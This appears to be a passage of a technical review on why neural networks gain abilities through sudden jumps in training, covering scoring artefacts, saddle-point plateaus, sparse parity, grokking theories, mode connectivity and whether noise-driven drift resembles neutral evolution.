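If networks gain an ability through a rapid jump at an unpredictable time, most runs should either have it or lack it at the end of training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found this pattern in several tasks. In one, transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained networks of each size from 200 random seeds. At many sizes, the scores split into a group of successful runs and a group of failures. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs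 mostly rose gradually, even where the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success.

In a counting task, the success rate first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. One-layer networks of every width failed to count beyond the lengths they were trained on. They were all nearly perfect at those lengths, so this looks like a real limit on what those networks can learn.

The researchers also made 80 copies of a trained Qwen language model with about 500 million weights, reset the last layers of each copy at random, and continued training them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required form. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored at about that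 level or higher. Much of the apparent jump in knowledge therefore came from the copies learning to follow the answer format.

When runs fall into two groups at the end of training, this suggests that the successful ones improved abruptly, because slow rises should leave some runs partway. If each rise took a tenth of training and could start at any time, about a tenth of the runs would be in the middle of one when training stopped. But the split does not prove that each successful run improved abruptly, because runs may also settle on different solutions. When trained to turn statements into questions, some networks learned to move the main verb, as English requires, while others learned to move the first verb in the sentence. A network that has settled on the wrong rule may never switch to the right one.

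### Can scoring create the jump?

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden gains in larger language models come from the all-or-nothing scoring described earlier. Most of the performance curves became smooth when they used graded measures instead, according to Hong and Hong's summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Schaeffer and colleagues' argument was about model size, but it applies equally to improvement during training.

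Suppose a task has ten steps, an answer counts only if all ten are right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If accuracy on each step rises evenly from 50% to 100% during training, the overall score changes as follows.

| Share of training completed | Accuracy on each step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 80% | 10.7% |
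| 80% | 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column alone shows little progress in the first half of training. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 39% of the run, which is not extremely sudden, but on a task with 100 steps it would take only about 4%. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make a smooth improvement look both late and abrupt, especially on long tasks.

Multiplying accuracy across steps can't explain every jump. For a ten-step task to go from 10% to 90% within 1% of training, accuracy on each step would have to rise by about 20 percentage points in that time. The Pythia prompts needed only a one-token answer, so there were no separate steps to multiply. Baherwani and colleagues used a threshold to decide when an ability was present, but the probability of the right token also jumped in the runs they plot.

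Slow progress can still be hard to see in a graph of probability when the probability is close to zero. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the change is barely visible on a linear scale, but the loss on that token halves, from 9.2 to 4.6. A flat loss curve is therefore better evidence than a flat probability curve that little was happening before a jump.

Induction heads and the task with 16 input bits both produced sudden changes in loss. Chen and colleagues report that the jumps in BERT also appear on graded measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* still found two groups of runs when it measured the highest loss on any token of a sum instead of whether the whole sum was correct. The Qwen copies also remained divided when the researchers measured loss, and the low-scoring copies split into groups that could not be seen from accuracy.

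Grokking is not just a result of how performance is scored either. In the division task, the loss on unseen examples rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and only then began to fall, so the long period of poor accuracy did not hide a steady improvement. The late improvement is therefore real, though slower than it looks on a logarithmic graph.

Hong and Hong's own experiment is less convincing. They trained a network with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and found a transition in the words it produced but not in the loss. One of their measures was the number of correct words. A word is correct only if all its letters are, so a gradual improvement in letter accuracy could produce the same pattern.

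The objection therefore doesn't explain the jumps in loss, and it probably doesn't explain the jumps on the Pythia prompts either. It is less certain how quickly the Pythia models changed, because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. That gap covers about 2 billion tokens of text, almost as much as the whole period in which induction heads formed. Schaeffer and colleagues also left some jumps across model sizes unexplained. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, they found that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest rises in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remained sharp.

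### Averages that hide jumps

The choice of measure can also make real jumps look smooth. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model could master one copying prompt well before another, even though it often used some of the same attention heads for both. If a model masters 100 prompts one by one over a quarter of its training, its average score rises gradually even though its score on each prompt jumps. Averaging over seeds has the same effect when each run jumps at a different time.

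The overall training loss averages over so many predictions that it can hide a sudden gain in one ability. Suppose a new ability affects one token in 10,000 and reduces the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then falls by only 0.0005, which is far too little to notice. Olsson and colleagues argue that learning arithmetic would likewise barely change the loss curve, whereas induction heads affect enough tokens to produce a visible bump. Baherwani and colleagues favour the hypothesis that the smooth fall in a language model's loss is the sum of many small jumps, but their experiments on Pythia show only four kinds of jump, all in models with fewer than a billion weights.

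## What happens inside a network before the jump?

Before many of these jumps, a network's weights move steadily towards the solution while its measured performance hardly changes. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where researchers worked out what the finished network computes and found traces of that computation developing during the plateau. Researchers still disagree about why this progress takes so long in grokking, though recent experiments have refuted the claim that weight decay is always needed.

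### Smooth growth that looks sudden

Suppose that a measures how much of a solution a network has built, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that it grows at the rate

da/dt = a × (1 − a).

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to what already exists, and slow at the end because little remains to be built. If *a* starts at 0.000001, it takes 9.2 units of time to reach 1%, another 2.4 to reach 10%, and another 4.4 to reach 90%. On an ordinary graph this looks like a plateau followed by a jump, but nothing special happens when the jump begins. Throughout the plateau, *a* grows tenfold about every 2.3 units, so it rises in an almost straight line on a logarithmic scale.

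The starting value of *a* determines how long the plateau lasts but not how fast the jump is. If *a* starts a thousand times lower, the plateau lasts 6.9 time units longer, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 4.4 units. The same equation describes how a useful mutation spreads through a population, which is why the flask of citrate-using bacteria seemed to turn cloudy within days.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed how such an equation arises in neural networks. They studied deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. Several such layers can compute nothing that a single layer could not, but they learn differently because the output depends on products of weights. In the simplest case, the output is u × v and the desired output is s. The slope for u is proportional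 to v, and the slope for v is proportional to u, so each weight holds the other back while both are small. If the two weights are equal, their product a = u × v grows at the rate

da/dt = 2a × (s − a).

With s = 1, this is the equation above running twice as fast. The two-weight network from the start of this report, with both weights starting at 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, follows the same curve. One unit of time corresponds to 50 training steps.

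Real data contain relationships of different strengths. Saxe and colleagues found that the time a linear network needs to learn a relationship is inversely proportional to the relationship's strength. The network therefore learns the strongest relationship first, and its loss can fall in steps. Their exact solution assumes specially chosen starting weights, but simulated linear networks that started from small random weights followed nearly the same curves. A nonlinear network on the same task did too, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

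The plateau in the two-weight example occurs because the point where both weights are zero is a saddle point. The loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. A network that starts near a saddle point moves away very slowly at first, because the gradient there is almost zero, and then speeds up. Training may also lead from one saddle point to the next, which produces a series of plateaus and drops. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), mathematicians have proved this for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but not for the whole training of deeper networks.

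A population drifting on a neutral network may be no closer to its jump after a long wait than it was at the start. Near a saddle point, the slope is tiny but keeps the same direction, so each step brings the jump closer.

### Searching for a few bits

A plateau could also end by luck. On a task such as finding three relevant bits among 16, training might search combinations at random until it hit the right one, and the loss would then drop without any earlier progress.

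Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested this explanation on odd-or-even tasks called sparse parity, in which k of the n input bits are relevant. When three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible triples. Networks of many designs nevertheless solved small versions of the task. Most stayed near chance for a long time and then improved quickly.

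Barak and colleagues ran a million random trials and found none that finished much sooner than the median. If training were a random search, about 7% of the trials, or nearly 70,000, should have finished within a tenth of the median time, because a random search is at least as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one. Runs that began with the same weights also finished at similar times even when they trained on different examples, so their timing depended mostly on their initial weights.

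Results from wider networks also suggested that training is not a random search. If it were, a wider network would make more attempts at once and finish correspondingly sooner, but beyond a certain width the training time stopped falling. This casts some doubt on the suggestion in the previous section that extra attention heads help by giving a model more chances to find the right pattern, although Barak and colleagues varied network width, not the number of heads.

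The gradient can guide the network because it differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the first step. For example, Barak and colleagues analyse a single neuron that adds up its inputs, written as +1 or −1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1. If two of 11 bits are relevant, the average gradient raises each relevant weight by 0.123 and lowers each irrelevant one by 0.014, both multiplied by the learning rate. One neuron cannot solve the task, but its first update already changes the relevant weights about nine times as much as the irrelevant ones.

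This difference shrinks quickly as the number of relevant bits grows. A network needs roughly n^(k−1) examples to detect it, so each additional relevant bit multiplies the number of examples by about n. A steady push can therefore be too weak to matter within a realistic training run. Barak and colleagues found that training time grew faster on long inputs than the results on short ones suggested, which fits the earlier finding that networks given 32 bits learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps.

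Barak and colleagues could follow all of training in an idealised network that multiplies k separate sums. With three sums, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², while the irrelevant weights do not change. A relevant weight that starts at 1 reaches 2 after 0.5 units of time, 10 after 0.9 and 100 after 0.99. At first the many irrelevant weights outweigh the relevant ones. Barak and colleagues proved that, on long inputs, the network's error rate is at least 49% for nearly all of the training time.

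Progress during the plateau was directly observable in ordinary networks. The largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value rose in a way that distinguished these runs from training on meaningless labels. The plateau depended on the network's design as well as on the task. Two wide networks with an unusual kind of neuron had no plateau, and their error seemed to fall from the start.

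### Addition on a circle

Researchers call a number like this a progress measure because it changes gradually inside the network before performance changes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, built more specific measures after working out how a trained network solved its task. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon learned these pairs but got most of the others wrong until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs then rose to nearly 100%.

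The finished network treats each number as an angle, like a mark on a clock face with 113 marks. It adds two numbers by combining their angles. A sum that passes the top of the clock starts again from 0, which leaves the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network uses five such clocks at once. A step from one number to the next covers 14 marks on the first clock, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks on the others. The network scores each possible answer by taking the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum on each clock, then adding the five cosines. The right answer has an angle of zero on every clock, so it scores 5 if the clocks count equally. An answer that is off by 8 scores almost 1 on the first clock, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one mark short of a full turn, but it scores only about 1.4 over all five.

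A set of weights that carries out a computation like this is called a circuit. To check that the network relied on this circuit, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five clocks, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the clocks, which suggests that the network used little else.

They then applied the same tests to earlier checkpoints. One progress measure is the loss when only the five clocks contribute to the output. The other is the loss on the training pairs with the clocks removed, which shows how much the network still depends on memorised answers.

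| Phase | Passes through the training data | Loss on unseen pairs | Loss with only the clocks | Training loss without the clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 passes, the network shifted from memorised answers to the clocks without any visible change in its results. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that its answers to unseen pairs remained wrong because the memorised solution added noise that drowned out the new circuit. The jump came only when weight decay removed the memorised solution, some time after most of what the network needed was in place.

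Nanda and colleagues could measure this progress only in hindsight, because they had to know which five clocks the finished network would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as the usual procedure. Their measures are also specific to one task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) needed different measures for modular addition and modular multiplication. Even for addition, networks with other designs or training settings learn different circuits, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports. The case shows that hidden progress can precede a jump by thousands of passes, but not how often that happens in larger models.

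### Repeated answers and slow attention

In abrupt learning, the network may have nothing to memorise, because it trains on fresh examples at every step. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this case with a one-layer, one-head transformer trained without weight decay. It received 16 numbers and had to copy the first one, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the input began 3, 5, 16, 2, the output should begin 3, 8, 4, 1.

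The network quickly learned to copy the first number, but its loss then barely moved between about step 50 and step 150. During this plateau it mostly repeated itself, and after some 50 steps about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. The vectors representing different positions had also become almost parallel, with an average similarity of about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Neither effect was present at the start, so early training had produced them. Repetition seems easy to learn, since the loss had no noticeable plateau when the correct output was the first number repeated.

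Meanwhile, the attention head was slowly improving. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of its attention that fell on the numbers needed for each answer. This share grew from near 0 to about 80% over training, and had already risen noticeably during the plateau, as the repetition and similarity declined.

Researchers tested whether attention determined the length of the plateau by changing the attention during training. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start made the network learn faster, and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau longer.

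Strengthening the right attention supplies part of the solution, as did copying attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints. Gopalani and Hu therefore compared it with supplying other parts, including the embeddings, which turn each number into a form the network can process. When they copied the attention weights and embeddings from a trained network and retrained the rest, the plateau disappeared. When they supplied only the embeddings, or the layer that processes each position after attention, a long plateau remained. Slow learning of attention was therefore the main obstacle on this task, though Gopalani and Hu do not know why it was slow.

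Large language models pass through a similar state very early in training. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity between representations at different positions rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many outputs repeated one token. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These measurements do not show that attention was improving unseen at the time, or that anything comparable happens before late jumps.

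### Why does grokking take so long?

Escape from a saddle point can explain why a loss stays high and then drops. In grokking, the training loss is already close to zero before the jump, so something else has to move the network away from a solution that fits the training examples.

Weight decay can do this by favouring solutions with smaller weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a network that multiplies each of two numbers by its own weight and adds the results. The network's only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example, but weights of 1.8 and 0.2 would give 6.4 for 3 + 5.

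The network fits its example in about ten steps. Weight decay then shrinks the sum of the squared weights, which is 3.28 for weights of 1.8 and 0.2 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1. After a few hundred steps, both weights are close to 1 and the network can add any two numbers. The difference between the weights shrinks at a rate proportional to the strength of weight decay, so halving the weight decay doubles the time this takes. The improvement comes late but isn't abrupt, because the difference shrinks fastest at the beginning.

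Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, add a second circuit to this picture. One circuit memorises the training examples, and the other generalises to unseen ones. The memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, but the generalising circuit does not. With enough examples, the generalising circuit therefore gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, which makes it more efficient. If the network also learns the generalising circuit more slowly, the memorising circuit dominates first, and weight decay later causes the generalising circuit to replace it. In a simplified simulation, grokking disappeared when Varma and colleagues made the generalising circuit less efficient, and also when they made it as quick to learn as the memorising circuit.

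Varma and colleagues predicted from their theory that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if it continued training on a much smaller set of examples, because memorising would become more efficient again. They report that this happened. They also found the partial improvement they had predicted near the point where both circuits are equally efficient, with one network levelling off at 83% accuracy on unseen examples.

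Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to an initial period of "lazy" training, in which the network barely changes the features it extracts from its input and only adjusts how it combines them, much like a linear model. This can be enough to fit the training examples even if the features suit the task badly. The network finds a solution that works on unseen examples only later, in the "rich" regime, when the features themselves change. The delay also requires an intermediate amount of data. With too little, the network cannot find the general solution, and with too much, it improves on training and unseen examples together.

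A third explanation concerns the raw scores that a network gives to each possible answer, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which changes none of its answers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that this scaling dominated training after the network had fitted its examples. They argue that it delays the search for a better solution.

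A large lead for the right answer can also stop the search completely. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. When the score of the right answer is more than about 16 points ahead of every other score, rounding removes the others from the calculation. The loss on that example becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient that would strengthen the right answer.

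| Explanation of the delay | Expected result without weight decay | What should shorten or remove the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay slowly favours a cheaper circuit | No replacement of one circuit by the other | Stronger weight decay |
| The network starts with lazy training | Grokking remains possible, but may come later | Smaller starting weights or larger desired outputs |
| Training mostly scales up the scores | Grokking occurs unless rounding stops it first | Updates that do not merely scale the scores |

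### Tests of the rival explanations

Several experiments have produced grokking without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 40% of the pairs in modular addition. With ordinary softmax and no weight decay, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed at chance. When they replaced softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores instead of exponentially, the networks grokked as their weights grew substantially. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights grew. These results show that a network can reach a general solution without small weights, and that a jump does not require weight decay to remove memorised answers.

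These results suggest a different explanation for why Nanda and colleagues' network never grokked without weight decay or some similar constraint. Rounding may have stopped training before the new circuit could form. Consistent with this, Prieto and colleagues found that networks without weight decay made more progress on unseen pairs when they calculated softmax with greater precision, and less with lower precision. Nanda and colleagues' interpretation of their own network may still be right, since it was trained with weight decay and its weights did shrink.

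Other interventions remove the delay. Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that only scales the scores, and report that networks then generalised quickly. In keeping with the lazy-training account, *Position* (2025) describes experiments in which smaller starting weights or larger desired outputs also removed the delay. In a simpler change, Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own separate symbol. The network could then no longer memorise the pairs so easily, and it improved on training and unseen pairs together. This shows that the late jump depended on how they presented the problem and was not inherent to modular addition.

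The role of weight size is less clear. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks with different designs or settings grokked at nearly the same average weight size, about 0.022, which suggests a threshold. But weight decay was shrinking the weights in all of them, so they could have reached a similar size by then without that size causing them to grok. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) tests this better by keeping the total size of the weights fixed while moving weight between layers. The time to grokking still changed by a factor of 2.2 for arithmetic modulo 59 and 1.7 for modulo 97, so total size is not the only influence on timing, at least in these networks.

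None of these explanations has ruled out the others, and they are partly compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the first two mathematically. In its analysis, a network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then weight decay slowly moves it towards the rich one. Rounding errors explain why some networks never complete this change. The efficient-circuit account has the most distinctive successful prediction, that a network loses the ability on a smaller data set, but it applies only to training with weight decay.

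Without weight decay, a jump may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that a network grokked but later lost its ability on unseen examples, after about 10 million steps on the same data. The cheaper-circuit account does not predict this loss. A late gain was also nearly lost in the citrate experiment, when competition almost eliminated the first citrate users.

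In all three explanations, weight decay or the small part of the gradient that still improves the solution pushes the network in a consistent direction. Noise in training could also make the network move at random among solutions with equal loss, but none of the explanations depends on this.

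## Does neutral drift prepare jumps in neural networks?

Training can move a neural network's weights a long way without changing the loss, which is similar to neutral evolution. But there is little evidence that random movement at constant loss prepares a jump. When such movement has led to a new ability, weight decay or training noise was pushing the weights in a consistent direction, whereas neutral mutations have no such push.

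### Different weights, same loss

The earlier two-weight network, whose output u × v should equal 1, has zero loss when its weights are 1 and 1, 2 and 0.5, or 10 and 0.1. These settings lie on a curve, and the network could move along it indefinitely without changing its loss. Large networks can move in many more directions. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, point out that each training example usually rules out only one direction. A network with a million weights that has learned 10,000 examples, each with a single number as its answer, could still move in 990,000 directions without getting any of the examples wrong.

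Some of these movements never matter. If two neurons in the same layer swap all their connections, the network computes the same outputs as before and, under plain gradient descent, keeps learning in the same way. Other movements don't change the training loss but do change the answers to unseen examples. For the network trained only on 1 + 1 = 2, many pairs of weights fit the example, but only weights of 1 and 1 add every pair of numbers correctly. Drift can prepare an ability only if it changes what the network computes or how it learns next.

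### Paths between trained networks

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. showed that separately trained networks often lie on one connected set of low loss. This finding is called mode connectivity, where a mode is a trained solution. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how the researchers trained a network twice from different random weights, then searched for a curve between the two results along which the loss stayed low. They found one even for an image classifier with 164 layers. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), researchers had previously expected isolated solutions with high loss between them.

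The curves can be as simple as two straight pieces, as *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) notes. A single straight line between two networks often crosses higher loss. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures this barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends. Part of the barrier arises only because the two networks have arranged equivalent neurons differently. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, 2025) corrected for this and other symmetries, and found straight lines with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models.

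Networks along a connecting curve make different predictions on test examples, so they are not just rearranged copies of one another. In this way the curve resembles a neutral network of genotypes, whose members are equally fit but can reach different improvements.

But training does not necessarily follow a path just because one exists. Researchers find these curves with a search that is given both endpoints, and *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that existing methods can still fail to connect independently trained networks. Some solutions may have no low-loss path between them, as in a two-layer example in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*. Both endpoints are also networks that have already learned their task, so mode connectivity is relevant to grokking, where the training loss is near zero before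 the jump, but has little bearing on the high-loss plateau that precedes abrupt learning.

### How noise moves the weights

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The gradient for a batch differs from the gradient for all the data, and this sampling noise can move the weights without changing the loss. The resulting movement is often directional rather than aimless.

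The two-weight network shows why. Suppose that the desired output is 0.5 or 1.5 at random instead of always 1. Let r be the error on a given step, meaning the output minus the desired output. The step subtracts α × r × v from u, and α × r × u from v, where α is the learning rate. For the squares of the weights this gives

new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) × (1 − α² × r²).

The sign of r is random, but r² is always positive, so every step brings the squares of the two weights closer together while the output stays near 1. If the weights start at 2 and 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the difference between their squares halves about every 27,000 steps. With half the learning rate, this takes about four times as long.

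The network drifts towards the point where both weights are 1. This is the flattest point on the curve, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss least there. A common measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss. In this network it equals u² + v², which falls from 4.25 at the start to 2.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for very small learning rates α, over roughly 1/α² steps. Noise of equal strength in every direction makes the weights both diffuse along the set of equal loss and drift towards flatter regions. Noise in the desired outputs, as in the example above, produces only the drift. The proof assumes that the network stays near one connected set of solutions. It covers plain SGD but not Adam, which is used to train most large language models.

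This drift can improve a network's answers to new examples. Li and colleagues analyse a model that must learn which few of its many inputs matter. From very large starting weights, gradient descent without noise fits the training examples, but with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, its expected error on new examples is at least 90% of the error from always answering zero. With noisy labels, the number of examples the model needs to generalise well grows only in proportion to the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs. The improvement comes from slow movement after the model has fitted its examples, but the proof does not show whether the improvement would be abrupt.

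Flatter weights can make a network slower to adapt. In the two-weight network, the output responds to an error at a speed proportional to u² + v², which also measures sharpness. At weights of 1 and 1, the network therefore corrects a new error less than half as fast as it did at 2 and 0.5.

Sampling noise can also disappear. If a network fits every training example exactly, the error is zero whichever examples a batch contains, and the weights stop moving. Mutations, by contrast, keep arising no matter how well adapted a population is.

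### Representations that wander

Some networks drift randomly. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, tried to explain an observation from a part of the brain that processes smells. Its response to an odour changes over days, more slowly if the odour is familiar, even though identification of the odour stays stable.

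In one study, a two-layer linear network learned to reproduce its input from examples drawn one at a time from a fixed source, with a penalty on large weights. More than 10,000 copies then continued training from the same solution, each on different random examples. The hidden layer's response to a given input slowly rotated at random, while performance stayed stable. As in the brain, the response changed more slowly for frequent inputs.

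The speed of this drift grows with the cube of the learning rate and, when the penalty is small, with roughly the fourth power of the penalty. Without the penalty there is no drift, because the network fits every example exactly. With ten inputs, a learning rate of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.04, the paper's formula implies that a response would typically need about 200 billion steps to turn by 57 degrees. With three inputs and a learning rate and penalty of 0.1 each, it would need about 7 million.

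Pashakhanloo and Koulakov did not test whether drift makes a new ability more likely, and in their linear network it could not. Rotating the hidden layer of such a network, like swapping its neurons, changes neither its outputs nor how it learns afterwards. In a nonlinear network, drift could change later learning, but their experiment does not show that the change would be useful.

### Exploration that stops

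In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SGD to train a network to recognise handwritten digits, then restarted training from successive checkpoints, much as biologists replay evolution from frozen samples. Each restart used all the examples at once, which removes the sampling noise, so the network descended within whichever valley of the loss it already occupied.

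Branches from later checkpoints ended in flatter valleys and had a lower loss on test images. But branches that started after a certain time all led to networks that misclassified nearly the same images. Yang and colleagues call this freezing, because noise no longer moves the network from one valley to another. They repeated the experiment 20 times for each of many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Stronger noise delayed freezing and led to final networks in flatter valleys, though test accuracy varied little.

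The results show that noisy training can change where a network ends up, but they do not isolate the effect of drift at constant loss. The training loss was still falling between checkpoints, so the later branches also started from a lower loss.

Freezing may even be evidence against random exploration as a cause of late jumps. Under most settings, it happened by the time the network first got every training example right. If the same is true of networks that grok, they stop moving between valleys before their long plateau begins. They could still drift within one valley, as in the analysis by Li and colleagues.

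### Mutation and selection in a network

Researchers can also train a neural network by mutation and selection, which allows a more direct comparison with evolution. In the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, each step moves a weight on average by

−(β × σ² / 2) × slope,

where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β sets how strictly selection rejects changes that raise the loss. Random noise of typical size σ comes on top of this average. On level ground the slope is zero and selection accepts every mutation, so the weights wander at random. With σ = 0.001, each weight would typically have moved by about 1 after a million steps. This resembles neutral drift more closely than SGD does, because the noise doesn't depend on the data and never disappears.

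Whitelam and colleagues also consider strict selection, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The network's average speed then no longer depends on how steep the slope is. If the mutations are small enough, strict selection could therefore take a network off a gently sloping plateau much sooner than gradient descent could.

These results hold exactly only for vanishingly small mutations to a single network, so they leave out large mutations, changes to the network's structure and competition within a population. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) analyses an algorithm that tries many random changes and keeps the best. Its average step approaches that of SGD as the number of candidates grows and the steps shrink, but this takes an enormous number of candidates. Even in a network with only 100 weights, about one random change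 in 20 million points within 60 degrees of the gradient. With fewer candidates, the algorithm behaves like SGD with extra noise, and Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that neutral drift may play a similar role.

Their proof requires a nonzero slope, so it does not apply to a perfectly flat plateau. They also assume that mutations are rare enough for each to spread or disappear before the next arrives. This rules out clonal interference, which affected when Lenski's bacteria could evolve to use citrate. It also rules out cases where a minority lineage carries a neutral first mutation until the second one arises.

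In *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning*, Galván (2021) calls the general question of whether neutrality helps or hinders an evolutionary search "ill-posed". He argues that the answer depends on the problem, how a genome encodes a solution, and how the algorithm changes the genome. In one of his example encodings, a gene describes a part that the finished network does not use. Mutations in that gene are neutral, but they could matter if another mutation later connected the part. Galván offers no experiments and at the time knew of no study of neutrality in the evolution of deep networks.

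Galván's point about how an algorithm makes changes also applies to gradient descent. In the digital organisms that evolved learning, mutations could alter idle code that later became useful. Gradient descent cannot change idle weights this way, because a weight that has no effect on the output has zero gradient. Sampling noise doesn't move the weight either, since it comes from the same gradients. The weight changes only if weight decay shrinks it or a programmer adds another kind of noise.

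### Four kinds of preparation

Four kinds of change during a plateau could make a later jump more likely. Only random drift closely resembles neutral mutation.

| Change during the plateau | What moves the weights | Evidence of a link to a later jump |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift | Noise without a preferred direction | Little or none |
| Steered drift | Weight decay or noise that favours some solutions, at nearly constant loss | Good for weight decay in small networks that grok |
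| Progress under a weak gradient | A slope too small to see in the loss curve | Strong on artificial tasks |
| Features learned for another part of the objective | Improvement on other predictions | A direct test in BERT |

The best evidence for steered drift comes from small networks with weight decay. *The Geometry of Grokking* compares each training step in modular addition with the direction that shrinks the weights fastest while keeping the training loss at zero. The steps matched this direction most closely during the jump. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* proves that weak weight decay causes such drift, but this does not imply that the network gets better at unseen examples. The proof also excludes classifiers that separate their training examples perfectly, because without weight decay their weights would grow forever.

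*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) attributes all restructuring after memorisation to such biases of the optimiser. This is too strong as a general claim, because a network can classify every training example correctly while its loss still has a small slope, and some networks grok without any weight decay.

The sparse parity experiments by Barak and colleagues support the idea that a weak gradient drives progress before the jump. They are also evidence against random drift, because the timing of the jump depended mostly on the starting weights and not on which examples the network received.

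Features learned for another part of the objective are like mutations selected for another reason, such as the *gltA* mutation in Lenski's bacteria. In the clearest case, Chen and colleagues found that BERT's jump in grammatical ability depended on its having first learned to attend to related words. This attention lowered the loss as soon as it appeared, so it was not neutral.

### How to test for drift

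Researchers could adapt the replay experiments on bacteria and digital organisms to measure the effect of random drift directly. They would need a task with a long plateau, on which only some runs gain the ability. They could then branch perhaps 50 runs from each checkpoint, each with different random batches.

If later checkpoints did better, the cause could still be a weak gradient instead of drift. To separate the two before branching, researchers could train one group of networks on all the data at every step, which keeps the weak gradient and removes the sampling noise. They could update a second group using only the noise, which is the gradient for a random batch minus the gradient for all the data. They would have to check that the second group's loss stayed level. Each group would need versions with and without weight decay, to distinguish random drift from drift that weight decay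 steers. All the networks would then switch to the same ordinary training.

If random drift prepares the jump, networks moved only by noise should gain the ability more often or sooner than networks branched from the start of the plateau. Noise can bias movement towards flat regions, so researchers would also need to compare these networks with ones moved randomly by the same distance along directions of equal loss. With 50 runs per group, a rise in the success rate from 10% to 40% would be clear, but a rise from 10% to 20% could easily be due to chance.

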